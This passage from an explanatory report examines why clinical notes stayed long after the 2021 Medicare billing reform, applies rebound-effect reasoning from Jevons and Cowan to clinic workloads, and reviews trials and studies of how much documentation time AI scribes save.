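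The same study gives a reason to doubt that billing rules explain the whole difference. Americans spent 31 more minutes a day in the record, only 10 of them on notes. Orders took more than twice as long as they did abroad, and Americans received 33.8 messages a day against 12.8. The rules on counting findings have nothing to do with orders or messages. The study covered 348 American health systems but only 23 in all the other countries combined, and it wasn't designed to explain the gap. Comparisons between users of the same software show that something about American practice matters, but they don't separate the effects of payment, law, staffing and custom.

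### Medicare stops counting

A better test came on January 1, 2021, when Medicare switched office visits to the current rules, which base payment on decision making or time, regardless of the extent of the history and examination. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* quotes CMS's 2017 admission that the old guidelines were "potentially outdated", especially on the history and examination.

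In the example above, the extra sentence and the nine extra findings would no longer have increased the payment. If such text stayed in notes because of payment, notes should have become shorter.

*Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes* (Apathy, 2022) covered 303,547 physicians and other clinicians who used Epic from September 2020 to April 2021. Billing changed immediately. Level 5 visits, the most expensive kind, rose by 1.85 percentage points to 10.1% of visits, and level 3 visits fell by 2.41 points. Note length and time spent in the record did not change meaningfully.

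Some specialties changed their billing far more. *Outpatient Visit Current Procedural Terminology Code Level Selection Trends in Hand Surgery* found that level 4 visits rose from 7.8% of the total in spring 2019 to 50.5% in spring 2021. So ignorance of the new rules can't explain why notes stayed long. Apathy suggests that an organization can change its billing centrally, but shortening notes requires thousands of clinicians to each change how they write.

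Four months is a short time to break a habit. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes in US Centers for Medicare* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2023) covers a longer period, up to the end of 2021, for 18,392 physicians who used a rival system, Cerner. A year after the starting period, documentation time per visit had fallen by 6.6 seconds in orthopedics and 16.2 seconds in internal medicine, with family medicine and cardiology in between. Time had already been falling slightly before the reform, so the reform may not have caused even these small reductions. Between 54% and 57% of physicians in each specialty had become faster, compared with the roughly 50% expected from random variation alone.

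CMS had expected little more, estimating a saving of 19 seconds per visit, or about six minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients.

The longest follow-up comes from Epic's research group. In *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain 'Bloated'*, Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023) analyzed 1.7 billion notes by 166,318 outpatient clinicians. Between May 2020 and April 2023, the average note grew 8.1%, from 4,628 characters to 5,002, while the average time spent writing a note fell from 5.4 minutes to 4.8. About 40% of clinicians shortened their notes, but nearly 90% spent less time on each one.

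Dividing note length by time gives about 860 characters a minute at the start and 1,040 at the end. Hardly anyone types that fast, so much of the text must have come from templates, copying or some other source. Organizations whose notes became shorter had cut back on both templates and copying, while those whose notes grew had held template use steady and copied more. May 2020 is an odd starting point, since the pandemic had disrupted ordinary clinics, and the study has no group of clinicians unaffected by the reform. Notes might have grown faster without the reform, but the data do rule out a large general shortening.

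Doctors' own reports are more favorable. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, surveyed 87 primary care physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which had trained its staff in the new rules. Of these, 84% reported less time and effort on the review of body systems, and 41% reported less on the history of the illness and the examination. In logs for 64 of them, time per visit fell from 31.55 minutes to 30.39, just short of statistical significance. The doctors who felt the most relief were not the ones whose logged time had dropped.

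The two results are compatible if the old rules were tiresome mainly because doctors had to keep them in mind. Medical Xpress' *New AMA billing guidelines may not yet ease burden of EHR time* (2022) describes an AMA editorial that similarly argued that note length and active time are imperfect measures of burden. The AMA funded the UCSF survey, and its own panel had written the new code definitions. Family doctors nationally were less enthusiastic. In a 2021 AAFP survey, which appears in the same slides as Apathy's results, 39% of 407 respondents said the new guidelines had reduced their burden. Only about two-thirds of those, or roughly a quarter of all respondents, said they spent less time on documentation.

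### Why the text stayed

Deleting text takes effort and may not save the clinician any time. Apathy looked separately at clinicians who had shortened their notes and found that 55% to 64% of the net reduction came from shorter templates. Among those who wrote long notes, less copying accounted for another 27%. But clinicians saved time only when they typed less. A doctor who removes ten lines from a template still inserts it with the same few keystrokes, so most of the benefit goes to the next reader.

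A template written to satisfy the old rules keeps producing the old text until somebody edits it. Large organizations may have hundreds of templates, and whoever edits them has to decide whether each line is safe to remove. Auditors and lawyers can still ask for the note. In the AAFP's survey, 45% of respondents named unclear interpretation or guidance as a barrier to using the new rules, and a doctor who isn't sure what an auditor will want has good reason to leave everything in.

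In a commentary for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Apathy suggested that doctors might simply need more time to change writing habits they had developed over years of practice. Two more years of Epic data offer little support for this on average. Change may be more likely among new doctors who never learn the old rules, although they will learn to write from colleagues who did.

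Doctors may also have spent the time they saved on other parts of the note, which could improve it without making it shorter. In the UCSF survey, 27% reported spending more time and effort on the assessment and plan, where the doctor explains what is wrong and what to do about it. The new rules base payment on decisions, so this section now supports the bill, but it is also the one the next doctor most wants to read. The average answer moved from 5.7 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale from documenting mainly for billing to documenting mainly for patient care.

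Similar changes reached emergency departments in January 2023. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* lists reducing "note-bloat" among their aims and says that the earlier numerical standards had encouraged copying and rote box-checking. Given the experience with office visits, those habits probably won't disappear with the standards.

### Shorter templates and a 75% target

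Redesigning note templates has worked better than changing the billing rules, at least on a small scale. Rule and colleagues describe a study in which internal medicine residents at several hospitals received a standard template and were taught what a good note contains. The residents then wrote shorter and better notes, and finished them sooner. Two studies of pediatric templates, each at a single center, had similar results. The researchers recommended importing fewer long lists automatically and adding prompts for fresh thought from the doctor.

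These projects changed the software and the training together, while the 2021 reform mostly left that to each organization. They also had the advantage of working with supervised residents in a few departments, where someone was monitoring the notes, which would be hard to reproduce nationally. It is unclear whether notes stay short after the project team leaves.

Local programs can also try to reduce the hours doctors spend on documentation directly. Longhurst told the same conference that UC San Diego's "Home for Dinner" program had cut after-hours documentation time by a median of 75%. He is an executive describing his own organization's program, so the figure is best read as a sign of what intensive help might do for the doctors who receive it.

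The 25x5 initiative, a national campaign that grew out of a symposium in early 2021 and later moved to the American Medical Informatics Association, aimed to cut the documentation burden on US clinicians by 75% by 2025. It brought together people who had been working on the problem separately, but the measured changes fell far short of the goal. By spring 2023, average writing time per note in Epic had fallen by 11%, and notes had become longer.

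The target was also hard to define, because note length, documentation time and perceived effort moved in different directions after 2021. A campaign could report success or failure depending on which measure it chose.

### Did electronic records raise hospital bills?

If a fuller note could justify a higher code, software that filled in notes might also have raised bills. In September 2012 *The New York Times* reported that Medicare payments for visits billed at the higher levels had risen by 47% between 2006 and 2010 at hospitals that received federal money for electronic records, compared with 32% at hospitals that had received none. Within days the health secretary and the attorney general warned hospital associations by letter against using electronic records to obtain payments they were not due.

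Hospitals reasonably replied that doctors writing by hand often left out work they had done, so a higher bill might be a more accurate one. The newspaper's comparison also had a weakness, because it sorted hospitals by federal payments that began only in 2011, after its data ended. Hospitals that qualified early may already have been larger or better at billing.

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha made a more careful comparison in their 2014 paper, *No Evidence Found That Hospitals Are Using New Electronic Health Records to Increase Medicare Reimbursements*. They followed hospitals that adopted electronic records and hospitals that did not, and found that Medicare payments and the recorded severity of patients' illnesses rose at about the same rate in both groups.

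That is good evidence against a general surge in hospital bills, but it covers only inpatient stays. Medicare pays for those mainly by diagnosis and treatment, and hospitals already employed specialist coders to maximize payment for the diagnoses when records were on paper. Software therefore had less room to raise inpatient bills than bills from emergency rooms or doctors' offices, where the price depended on the items in the note. The negative finding and the newspaper's figures could both be right for the bills they cover.

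## When does a faster tool reduce the total amount of work?

A faster tool reduces total work only if the extra work that follows takes less time than the tool saves. People can fill the saved time in at least four ways. They may do the task more often, or do it to a higher standard. The tool may create new tasks, especially checking its output. Or managers may notice the faster pace and make it the target. Electronic records made text quicker to produce, and doctors ended up with more of it. Economists and historians were arguing about similar cases long before medical notes were computerized.

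### More furnaces

In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's use of coal. Many people expected efficiency to make the country's coal last longer, which Jevons called "wholly a confusion of ideas".

Jevons starts from the fact that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works times the average amount each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal to make the same iron, profits rise and attract new investors. The price of iron then falls, customers buy more, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Jevons's most striking example was Scotland, where the coal needed per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount while total consumption rose tenfold. If both figures are right, iron output grew more than thirtyfold.

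Missemer (2012) notes that people now remember the book mainly for this idea, which economists call the rebound effect. They usually express it as a share of the expected saving. With a rebound of 40%, 60% of the saving remains. Above 100%, total use rises, as it did in Scotland. But we can't tell from the Scottish figures how much of the growth came from efficiency, because Britain was industrializing quickly and demand for iron would presumably have grown even with wasteful furnaces, though more slowly.

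Jevons also made an exception for household fires, which used about a third of the country's coal. A family that saves coal does not use it to expand a business. He thought families could burn less with some loss of comfort, and that most of the coal they saved would remain for later generations.

A clinic does have a business to expand, although the mechanism differs from the one in the iron trade. An AI scribe doesn't make a visit cheaper for the patient, since Medicare sets the price by formula. But a clinic with a waiting list can fill a doctor's free slots without lowering the price, and every extra visit brings in revenue.

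People can also spend the saved time on a different activity. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on the environmental risks of AI, describes a "spare time" rebound, in which a robot does the household chores and its owner uses the free hours to shop or travel. A doctor who finishes notes early and starts on the inbox similarly fills the saved time, but with other work.

### The arithmetic of a clinic day

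Jevons's multiplication also works for a doctor's day. Suppose a doctor has N visits, and each takes d0 minutes of documentation and f minutes of everything else, including the time with the patient. The day lasts N(f + d0) minutes. A scribe then cuts documentation, meaning writing and checking together, to d1 minutes, and the clinic adds x visits. The new day lasts (N + x)(f + d1) minutes, which is shorter than the old one only if

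N(d0 − d1) > x(f + d1)

The left side is the time saved on the original visits, and the right side is the time the added visits take, including their notes. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Before | Scribe and one more visit | The same, with slower checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Documentation per visit | 8 min | 6 min | 7 min |
| Other work per visit | 24 min | 24 min | 24 min |
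| Total for the day | 640 min | 630 min | 651 min |

In the middle column, the scribe saves 40 minutes on the original 20 visits and the added visit takes 30 minutes, so the rebound is 75% and the doctor finishes 10 minutes earlier. In the last column, the drafts are longer and each takes one more minute to check. The saving drops to 20 minutes, the added visit takes 31, and the doctor finishes 11 minutes later than without the scribe.

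Rearranging the condition shows that the saving disappears if visits grow by (d0 − d1) / (f + d1). This is 2/30, or 6.7%, when documentation takes 6 minutes per visit, and 1/31, or 3.2%, when it takes 7. Both figures are small because notes took only a quarter of the doctor's time to begin with. Even if a scribe eliminated documentation completely, a one-third rise in visits would cancel the saving.

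The formula assumes that the other work per visit stays the same, which it may not. If a more complete record led to two more minutes of orders and follow-up per visit, that work would use up the 40 minutes even with no added patients. The formula also leaves out work that doesn't depend on visits, such as most portal messages.

### Ten times the laundry

The best-known study of rising standards is about housework. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan (1985) argued in *More Work for Mother* that modern American women spent as much time on housework as women had in colonial times. Household machines had mainly replaced the work of men, children and servants, and people had come to expect cleaner homes.

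Cowan reports in Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* that laundry took an average of 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. By the 1980s, a housewife with an automatic washer and dryer washed roughly ten times the weight of laundry her mother had. Men had given up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt now needed washing. Families changed both sheets each week, instead of moving the top sheet to the bottom and adding a clean one as they once had.

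Some of the work had also moved from one person to another. Many households, including some poor ones, had paid a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial laundry. The electric washer put both out of business, and housewives took over the washing. Electronic records similarly moved typing and order entry from clerks to doctors. In both cases the machine reduced the total labor needed for a given amount of work, but the person using it could still be busier.

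The car brought new tasks. Once customers could drive, shops stopped delivering, and children who used to walk to school needed lifts. Cowan quotes a time-use expert's 1974 estimate that women spent about a full working day a week on the road and in stores, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. Cowan's earlier article, *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (1976), makes a similar point about plumbing, which ended the need to carry water but added a bathroom to clean.

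Later research contradicts the claim that total hours stayed the same. That claim rested largely on a 1974 study by Joann Vanek, who used published tables from diaries that American homemakers kept between 1924 and 1932. In *Housework now takes much less time*, Gershuny and Harms (2016) compared the original diaries, many of them found in the US National Archives, with more recent ones. Time spent on cooking and cleaning had kept falling, while time spent on childcare and shopping had grown by a smaller amount.

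Changes in families and women's growing attachment to paid work explained little of this. Most of it came from changes in behavior, which Gershuny and Harms attribute partly to labor-saving technology. The diaries came from rural women, so the exact pattern may differ in cities. Still, this is better evidence than the published tables, so household machines probably did reduce total work.

The evidence supports Cowan's mechanisms better than her claim about total work. Shopping grew, as one would expect from her account of the car, and people did wash more clothes. The rebound was large but below 100%, so the added work offset only part of the time saved. Its size depends partly on what counts as work, since the early time studies disagreed about whether an hour at the playground with the children was work or leisure.

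Cowan also separates time from effort. Washing a sheet by hand without hot running water was exhausting, and nobody who had done it wanted to go back. Doctors could likewise find their work easier with a scribe while working the same hours. The doctors in San Francisco felt a similar relief after the 2021 billing reform, without a matching fall in their logged time.

### Checking and its leftovers

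A tool that drafts notes also adds work. Doctors have to read its draft more carefully than a note they wrote themselves, because they don't already know what the draft says.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes Grafström's model of academic work, in which AI reduces the effort on tasks it can automate, expands the ones that need human judgment, and creates new ones. The net effect could go either way, but in the model researchers probably end up working more. That result depends on the model's assumptions, and AI may well reduce the workload where there is less pressure to publish. So checking doesn't cancel the saving by itself, and it matters most where people are also under pressure to produce more.

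Checking also misses some errors, which somebody has to deal with later. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this with three quantities: the time a review takes, the chance that an error gets past it, and the rework that error causes. If one note in 50 contains a missed error that takes half an hour to sort out, that adds an average of 0.6 minutes per note, or nearly 13 minutes over 21 visits. The doctor in the example above, who was going to finish 10 minutes early, would instead finish about three minutes late.

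The rework may fall on someone else, such as a nurse or the next doctor, in which case the logs of the clinician who wrote the note would show only the time saved. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a workplace study by Niederhoffer and colleagues in which people who received poor AI-generated material spent substantial time correcting it. The English GP who complained that AI-drafted notes were slow to catch up on had a milder version of the problem.

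Uneven quality can also make notes wait longer, even when the average time per note falls. Suppose notes reach a doctor at random, ten minutes apart on average, and each takes exactly 8 minutes. By a standard formula from queueing theory, a note waits an average of 16 minutes before the doctor starts on it. Now suppose that with an AI scribe, nine notes in ten take 5 minutes, but one in ten has gone badly wrong and takes 30. The average time per note falls to 7.5 minutes, but the average wait rises to 22.5 minutes, because the formula uses the squares of the times, which gives very slow notes extra weight.

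These numbers are invented too, and a longer wait is a delay rather than extra work. But a doctor who falls behind during clinic may have to finish in the evening. *Queue & AI* therefore recommends that productivity studies report the full spread of completion times, including rework, not just the mean.

### When the new pace becomes the target

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analyzed the use of current performance to set future targets, a practice he considered almost universal in economic planning. A factory that does well this year gets a harder target next year, so its managers have to weigh the reward for good results now against the tougher demands that will follow. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, begin by explaining that planners set targets this way because the factory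 usually knows more than they do about what it can produce.

Workers face the same problem if an employer responds to higher output by demanding more or cutting the rate of pay. *Output restriction and the ratchet effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2018) found strong evidence that people limited their output in an experiment with a real task and piece-rate pay. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found a substantial ratchet effect when there was no competition in the experimental labor market. Competition nearly eliminated the effect, whether conditions favored the firms or the workers, presumably because an employer who raises the target too far loses people to one who doesn't.

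Many American doctors have productivity targets in work RVUs, so the same thing could happen to them. An employer could raise the target after introducing scribes, or pay less per RVU. The target could also rise without a deliberate decision. If an employer bases it on the median output of doctors elsewhere, it rises as those doctors adopt scribes and see more patients. Doctors without scribes would then have to meet the higher target.

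Doctors would also find it hard to hide a faster pace the way a factory can, because the EHR logs how long they spend on notes. They could still decline extra appointments if their contracts allow it. The experiments suggest that declining them would be easier in a city with several competing health systems than in a town with one hospital.

Ratcheting isn't inevitable. *When Piece Rates Work* examines cotton spinning in Lancashire, where workers and firms negotiated lists of standard piece rates. Firms didn't cut the rates when new techniques raised output, and workers didn't hold back their effort. The lists gave the spinners a share of the gains, and community standards helped enforce them. Competition protected workers in the laboratory, but both sides in Lancashire had reasons to limit competition, so an agreement protected workers instead. A health system could make a similar promise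 by fixing its visit targets and pay per RVU for several years after it introduces scribes.

### When work does fall

Total work falls most reliably when nobody wants more of the result. Home nursing, which Cowan's article describes, is a good example. Before vaccines and antibiotics, a case of pneumonia might mean six months of bed rest, with the mother as nurse. Medicine eliminated much of that work, and the number of cases did not rise in response. The closest equivalent in a clinic is documentation with a fixed format that a fixed number of patients need, such as a standard certificate.

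A faster tool also reduces total work when the standard is fixed, so that a note only has to contain a few agreed items and each one takes less time to write. A payment system can help by giving doctors no reason to add more, which may be why American organizations that receive a fixed sum per patient seem to have had shorter notes.

Workers can also keep the time if they control their own pace. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. People who had used generative AI for work in the past week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, though roughly half reported almost no change. There was almost no correlation (0.008) between the time they saved and the change in output they reported.

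Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the time they saved as leisure on the job. This is plausible, but the answers are workers' own estimates, and a correlation near zero means only that people who saved more time did not increase their output more, not that average output stayed the same. The survey also excluded breaks and idle time from working hours, so someone could report less work while still spending the whole day at the office.

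Time saved on notes is most likely to shorten the day for doctors whose number of appointments stays fixed. Two spare minutes between patients allow a short rest at best, because the next patient has an appointment. But after the last patient, these doctors can go home earlier or do less record work in the evening.

A tool can be worth having even if nobody's hours fall. Jevons credited cheap steam power with draining mines and carrying water to high ground. Cowan describes housewives from poor families who could keep larger homes cleaner than their mothers would have thought possible. In the worked example, adding a 21st patient would lengthen the day by 32 minutes without a scribe and by 11 minutes with a scribe and slow checking. The patient who gets the appointment benefits, but the doctor works the extra 11 minutes for free unless the employer pays for them.

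### Telling the causes apart

An evaluation that finds no shorter day needs further data to show where the time went.

| Possible cause | What to measure |
|---|---|
| More visits | Completed visits per clinic day and the length of the session |
| Higher standards | Length and content of notes for similar visits |
| New tasks | Time spent checking drafts in any app, and corrections after signing |
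| Raised targets | Visit or RVU targets and pay per RVU, before the rollout and for several years after |

Researchers can easily mistake the effect of raised visit targets for ordinary growth in visits. If the target goes up for everyone, doctors without scribes will also see more patients, and a difference-in-differences comparison of doctors with and without scribes may find almost no effect on visits. The higher target would appear in the doctors' contracts but not in the EHR logs.

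Higher standards and checking are also hard to separate, since both add minutes to each note. Looking at the doctor's edits can help. A doctor who keeps adding detail to an adequate draft is working to a higher standard, while one who mostly reads, corrects and deletes is checking. Note length alone isn't enough to tell them apart, since the notes in Epic's data grew longer while taking less time to write.

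An experiment could isolate the effect of added visits more clearly. A health system could assign scribes to doctors at random and hold the number of appointments fixed for a random half of the users. If the workday became shorter only for that half, added visits were probably taking up the time saved by the others. If it became shorter for neither half, researchers could next examine the notes themselves, the time spent checking them, and the other work in the record.

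## How much working time do AI scribes save?

In the best studies, AI scribes typically saved clinicians about 15 to 20 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of clinic, though one product in a randomized trial saved almost no time. The evidence that clinicians finish work earlier is much weaker, because time spent on records after hours fell only slightly, if at all, in most of the careful studies. Many clinicians still feel far less burdened, including some whose logged time hardly changed.

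### Two randomized trials

Early reports of large savings often had no comparison group. The AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* describes a rollout at The Permanente Medical Group in Northern California, where 3,442 physicians used a scribe in 303,266 visits over ten weeks. A review, *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, gives logged times for what is evidently the same group. Users' time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, but time also fell for colleagues who didn't use the scribe, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. The scribe might therefore account for about 12 seconds saved per visit. The average user recorded only about nine visits a week, which helps explain the small saving.

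Health systems still publish figures without a comparison group. AHA's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) reports a 27% reduction in note time per appointment at Intermountain Health in Utah, among clinicians who had used Microsoft's scribe at least ten times. Some of those clinicians might have become faster anyway, and people who find a tool useless tend to stop before using it ten times, so the figure mostly excludes them.

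Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival AI scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports the results for two months from November 2024. Compared with usual care, Nabla reduced time in notes by 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 17.2%. The reduction with DAX was 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase.

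This is only weak evidence that Nabla is the better product, because the intervals overlap and the published analyses compare each product with usual care, not with the other product.

Both figures also understate the time saved in visits where physicians used a scribe, because they are averages across all visits. Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. Suppose a note takes ten minutes without a scribe and seven with one, a saving of 30%. A physician who uses the scribe in three visits out of ten will average 9.1 minutes per note, a saving of 9%.

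If Nabla saved time only on the visits that physicians recorded, it cut the time spent on notes for those visits by about a third. Recording every visit might save less than a third, because physicians presumably chose the visits where they expected the scribe to help most. The smaller average saving across all visits is more useful to a health system deciding whether to buy licenses, because it reflects how much physicians used the software.

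The second trial took place at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. Afshar and Baumann's *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* describes a "stepped-wedge" design. All 66 clinicians eventually received a scribe made by the company Abridge, but they were randomly assigned to three groups that started six weeks apart. Over the 24 weeks of the trial, the researchers could compare clinicians who had the scribe with those still waiting for it, and each clinician with their own earlier work.

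These clinicians used the scribe far more than the UCLA physicians did, typically for about 71% of their notes. Their time in notes fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The confidence interval is 10 to 33 minutes. When the researchers removed the most extreme 0.5% of observations, the saving was almost the same, at 0.34 hours.

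The result for after-hours record work is less robust. The main analysis found a reduction of half an hour a day, and Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that figure without qualification. But Afshar and Baumann found that scaling each day to eight hours created some extreme values. For example, a clinician with one scheduled hour and one hour of evening work would count as doing eight hours of evening work per full day. Without the top 3% of observations, the reduction shrank to 0.19 hours, about 11 minutes, and was no longer statistically significant.

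The Wisconsin participants also had to see at least 20 patients a week, own an Apple device and be willing to use the scribe. Randomization made the comparison among them fair, but colleagues who don't want a scribe might save less time.

### Five health systems

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (JAMA, April 2026), is the largest controlled study. It followed 8,581 outpatient clinicians at five American academic health systems between June 2023 and August 2025. The study was not randomized, but used a difference-in-differences design to compare the 1,809 clinicians who received access to a scribe with the rest. It found savings of 16 minutes of documentation time and 13 minutes of total EHR time, along with about half an extra visit per week.

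The table shows their adjusted estimates for several groups, in minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Group with access to a scribe | Documentation time | Total EHR time | After-hours record work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −16.0 | −13.4 | −3.1* |
| Used it in at least half of visits | −27.3 | −21.3 | −5.5* |
| Primary care | −26.9 | −25.0 | −3.4* |
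| Surgical specialties | −7.0 | −2.8* | −5.1* |
| Attending physicians | −13.3 | −8.2 | +0.2* |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −27.6 | −39.3 | −19.7 |

AI scribes saved the whole group about 10% of documentation time and 3% of total EHR time. A clinician with 24 scheduled hours a week would spend 48 fewer minutes on notes.

Among clinicians who received a scribe, the raw average for documentation time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours per eight scheduled hours. Among the others, it rose from 2.55 to 2.66, so about half of the difference between the two changes comes from a rise among clinicians without a scribe. These averages are rough, because the "after" period at each health system began when its first clinician got access, before many of the others had it. But they suggest that the scribe may have saved as much time by preventing an increase as by reducing the time clinicians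 already spent.

That reading assumes that adopters' documentation time would also have risen without a scribe. Trends in the two groups before adoption were mostly similar, which supports the assumption. But clinicians opted in at four of the five health systems, and those who did already spent more time on notes and saw more patients. A clinician who signs up during an unusually bad month may well have a better month next, even without the software. Clinicians who sign up may also be trying other ways to cut documentation.

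Other features of the study lower the estimate. Rotenstein and colleagues counted everyone with access as an adopter, whether or not they used the scribe. Almost three-quarters of the clinicians without access came from Mass General Brigham, one of the five systems, and the researchers say including its data made the estimates more conservative.

The finding on after-hours work depends partly on the analysis. The main estimate was a reduction of 3.1 minutes, which was not statistically significant (the interval ran from a 6.8-minute reduction to a 0.5-minute increase). The reduction was significant when the analysis left out Mass General Brigham or the University of California, Davis, and when it used a different statistical method designed for staggered start dates. A small average reduction in after-hours work is therefore plausible. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants had a larger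 reduction of nearly 20 minutes, though only 198 of them had access to a scribe.

### Who saves the most

Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved almost three times as much documentation time as the other adopters. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* says that only 32% of users used it that often, but that percentage includes users whose level of use is unknown and counts them as light users. Among the 1,357 adopters with usage data, the share was 43%.

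Clinicians have good reason to use an AI scribe often if it works well for their patients and their way of talking, and to stop if it gives them poor drafts. Persuading those who get poor drafts to record more visits might not save them much time.

In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, a University of Chicago study, Pearlman, Wan and colleagues divided 125 volunteers into four groups by how often they used a scribe during a three-month pilot. Median note time fell from 10.5 to 6.8 minutes among those who used it in more than 80% of appointments, but did not change significantly among those who used it in fewer than 18%. The heaviest users had started with the longest note times, so they had more time to save.

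*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) examined 310 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who chose to adopt a scribe. For every additional 10% of visits with the scribe, documentation time was half a minute lower per scheduled hour, or four minutes per eight hours. Most of the saving again came from physicians who had previously taken longer than expected over their notes. A doctor who already writes a note in two minutes can't save much more than a minute, and may lose time if the draft needs careful reading.

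The time saved also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient in the notes section with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. A physician who switches from a human scribe to software may therefore do more documentation, although the software is presumably cheaper.

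### Where the saved minutes go

In the five-system study, documentation time fell by more than total EHR time. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time checking notes, answering messages or reviewing test results, which would be a form of rebound.

The study did not measure how clinicians used the saved time, and the 2.6-minute gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. In the raw averages, adopters' total EHR time fell by more than their documentation time.

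The Chicago results don't suggest that clinicians moved the saved time to other record work either. Pearlman and colleagues compared volunteers who used the scribe with 478 other clinicians, weighting the two groups to match on characteristics such as specialty, experience and previous note time. Per appointment, scribe users spent 1.8 fewer minutes on notes (15.9%) and 2.4 fewer minutes in the EHR overall (8.5%). If they had moved the saved time to other record work, total EHR time should have fallen by less than note time. After-hours documentation, appointment length and the number of appointments did not change significantly. The percentages may be larger than in the five-system study partly because the Chicago team left out volunteers who never used the scribe.

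EHR logs can't show what happens in the consulting room, so observers in Singapore timed nine clinicians during 169 consultations, some with an AI scribe and some without (Tan, 2026, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*). Documentation took 4.5 minutes per patient with the scribe and 5.3 without it, a 15% saving. Clinicians made eye contact with the patient for 77.1% of the consultation with the scribe, compared with 69.6% without it.

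Total time per patient, including preparation and the note, was 13.2 minutes with a scribe and 13.7 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Tan concludes that scribes shift clinicians' effort toward the patient without speeding up the clinic. The eye-contact figures support the shift in effort, but the claim about speed is less certain because the study was too small to rule out that total time fell by the full 0.8 minutes saved on documentation.

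In one emergency department, some documentation seems to have moved to after the shift. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) analyzed 10,344 visits under 100 attending physicians at Stanford, who decided visit by visit whether to use the scribe. On visits when they used it, they spent 72.6 fewer seconds (about 28%) on documentation during the shift, but 9.1 more seconds after the shift. Total EHR time fell by 56.6 seconds.

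The paper calculates that a doctor who used the scribe for all 20 patients in a shift would save about 24 minutes. In practice, the doctors used it in only 18.2% of visits. At that rate, they would save four or five minutes per shift.

The Stanford doctors also tended to use the scribe for simpler cases. Those patients were younger and less seriously ill, and 30% of them saw the doctor by video, compared with 10% of the others. The researchers adjusted for differences like these and then checked for any they had missed. If the scribed visits were easier, doctors should also have spent less time on orders and messages. They mostly did not, which is fairly reassuring.

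The team also randomly reshuffled which of each doctor's visits counted as scribed, and the effect disappeared. This check is less useful than the paper implies. It makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out that doctors used scribes more in easy visits, because reshuffling would break that link too.

Evidence from other hospital settings is only starting to appear. Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) describes a September 2026 study of several professions at more than one hospital site, which found a lower documentation burden with a scribe. The study compared results before and after the scribe was introduced, a design that makes it hard to separate the software's effect from other changes over the same months, as the Permanente figures show.

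I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) reports a clear reduction in after-hours work among primary care clinicians in Massachusetts within 50 days of starting a documentation program. The program combined AI drafts with a human virtual scribe, who can take on work that software leaves to the clinician, so the result may not apply to AI scribes alone.

### A 69% cut in the laboratory

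The savings look far larger in a simulated clinic. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* that scribes reduced documentation time by 69.1%. Nine primary care physicians in Toronto each saw four people playing patients, using a scribe for two of them. The team filmed the visits and timed what the physicians did.

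The researchers defined documentation as typing, handwriting and pasting the draft into the record. These tasks took an average of 329 seconds per visit without the scribe and 100 seconds with it. They did not count reading the draft, which is much of the work that remains when software writes the note.

The team also measured the time from the end of the conversation to the finished note. It increased from 155 seconds to 209 with the scribe, although the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Physicians scrolled through text for 40 seconds instead of 10, and waited about 29 seconds for the software to produce the note. The whole visit, including the note, took 861 seconds with the scribe and 923 without it, a saving of about 7% that could easily be due to chance.

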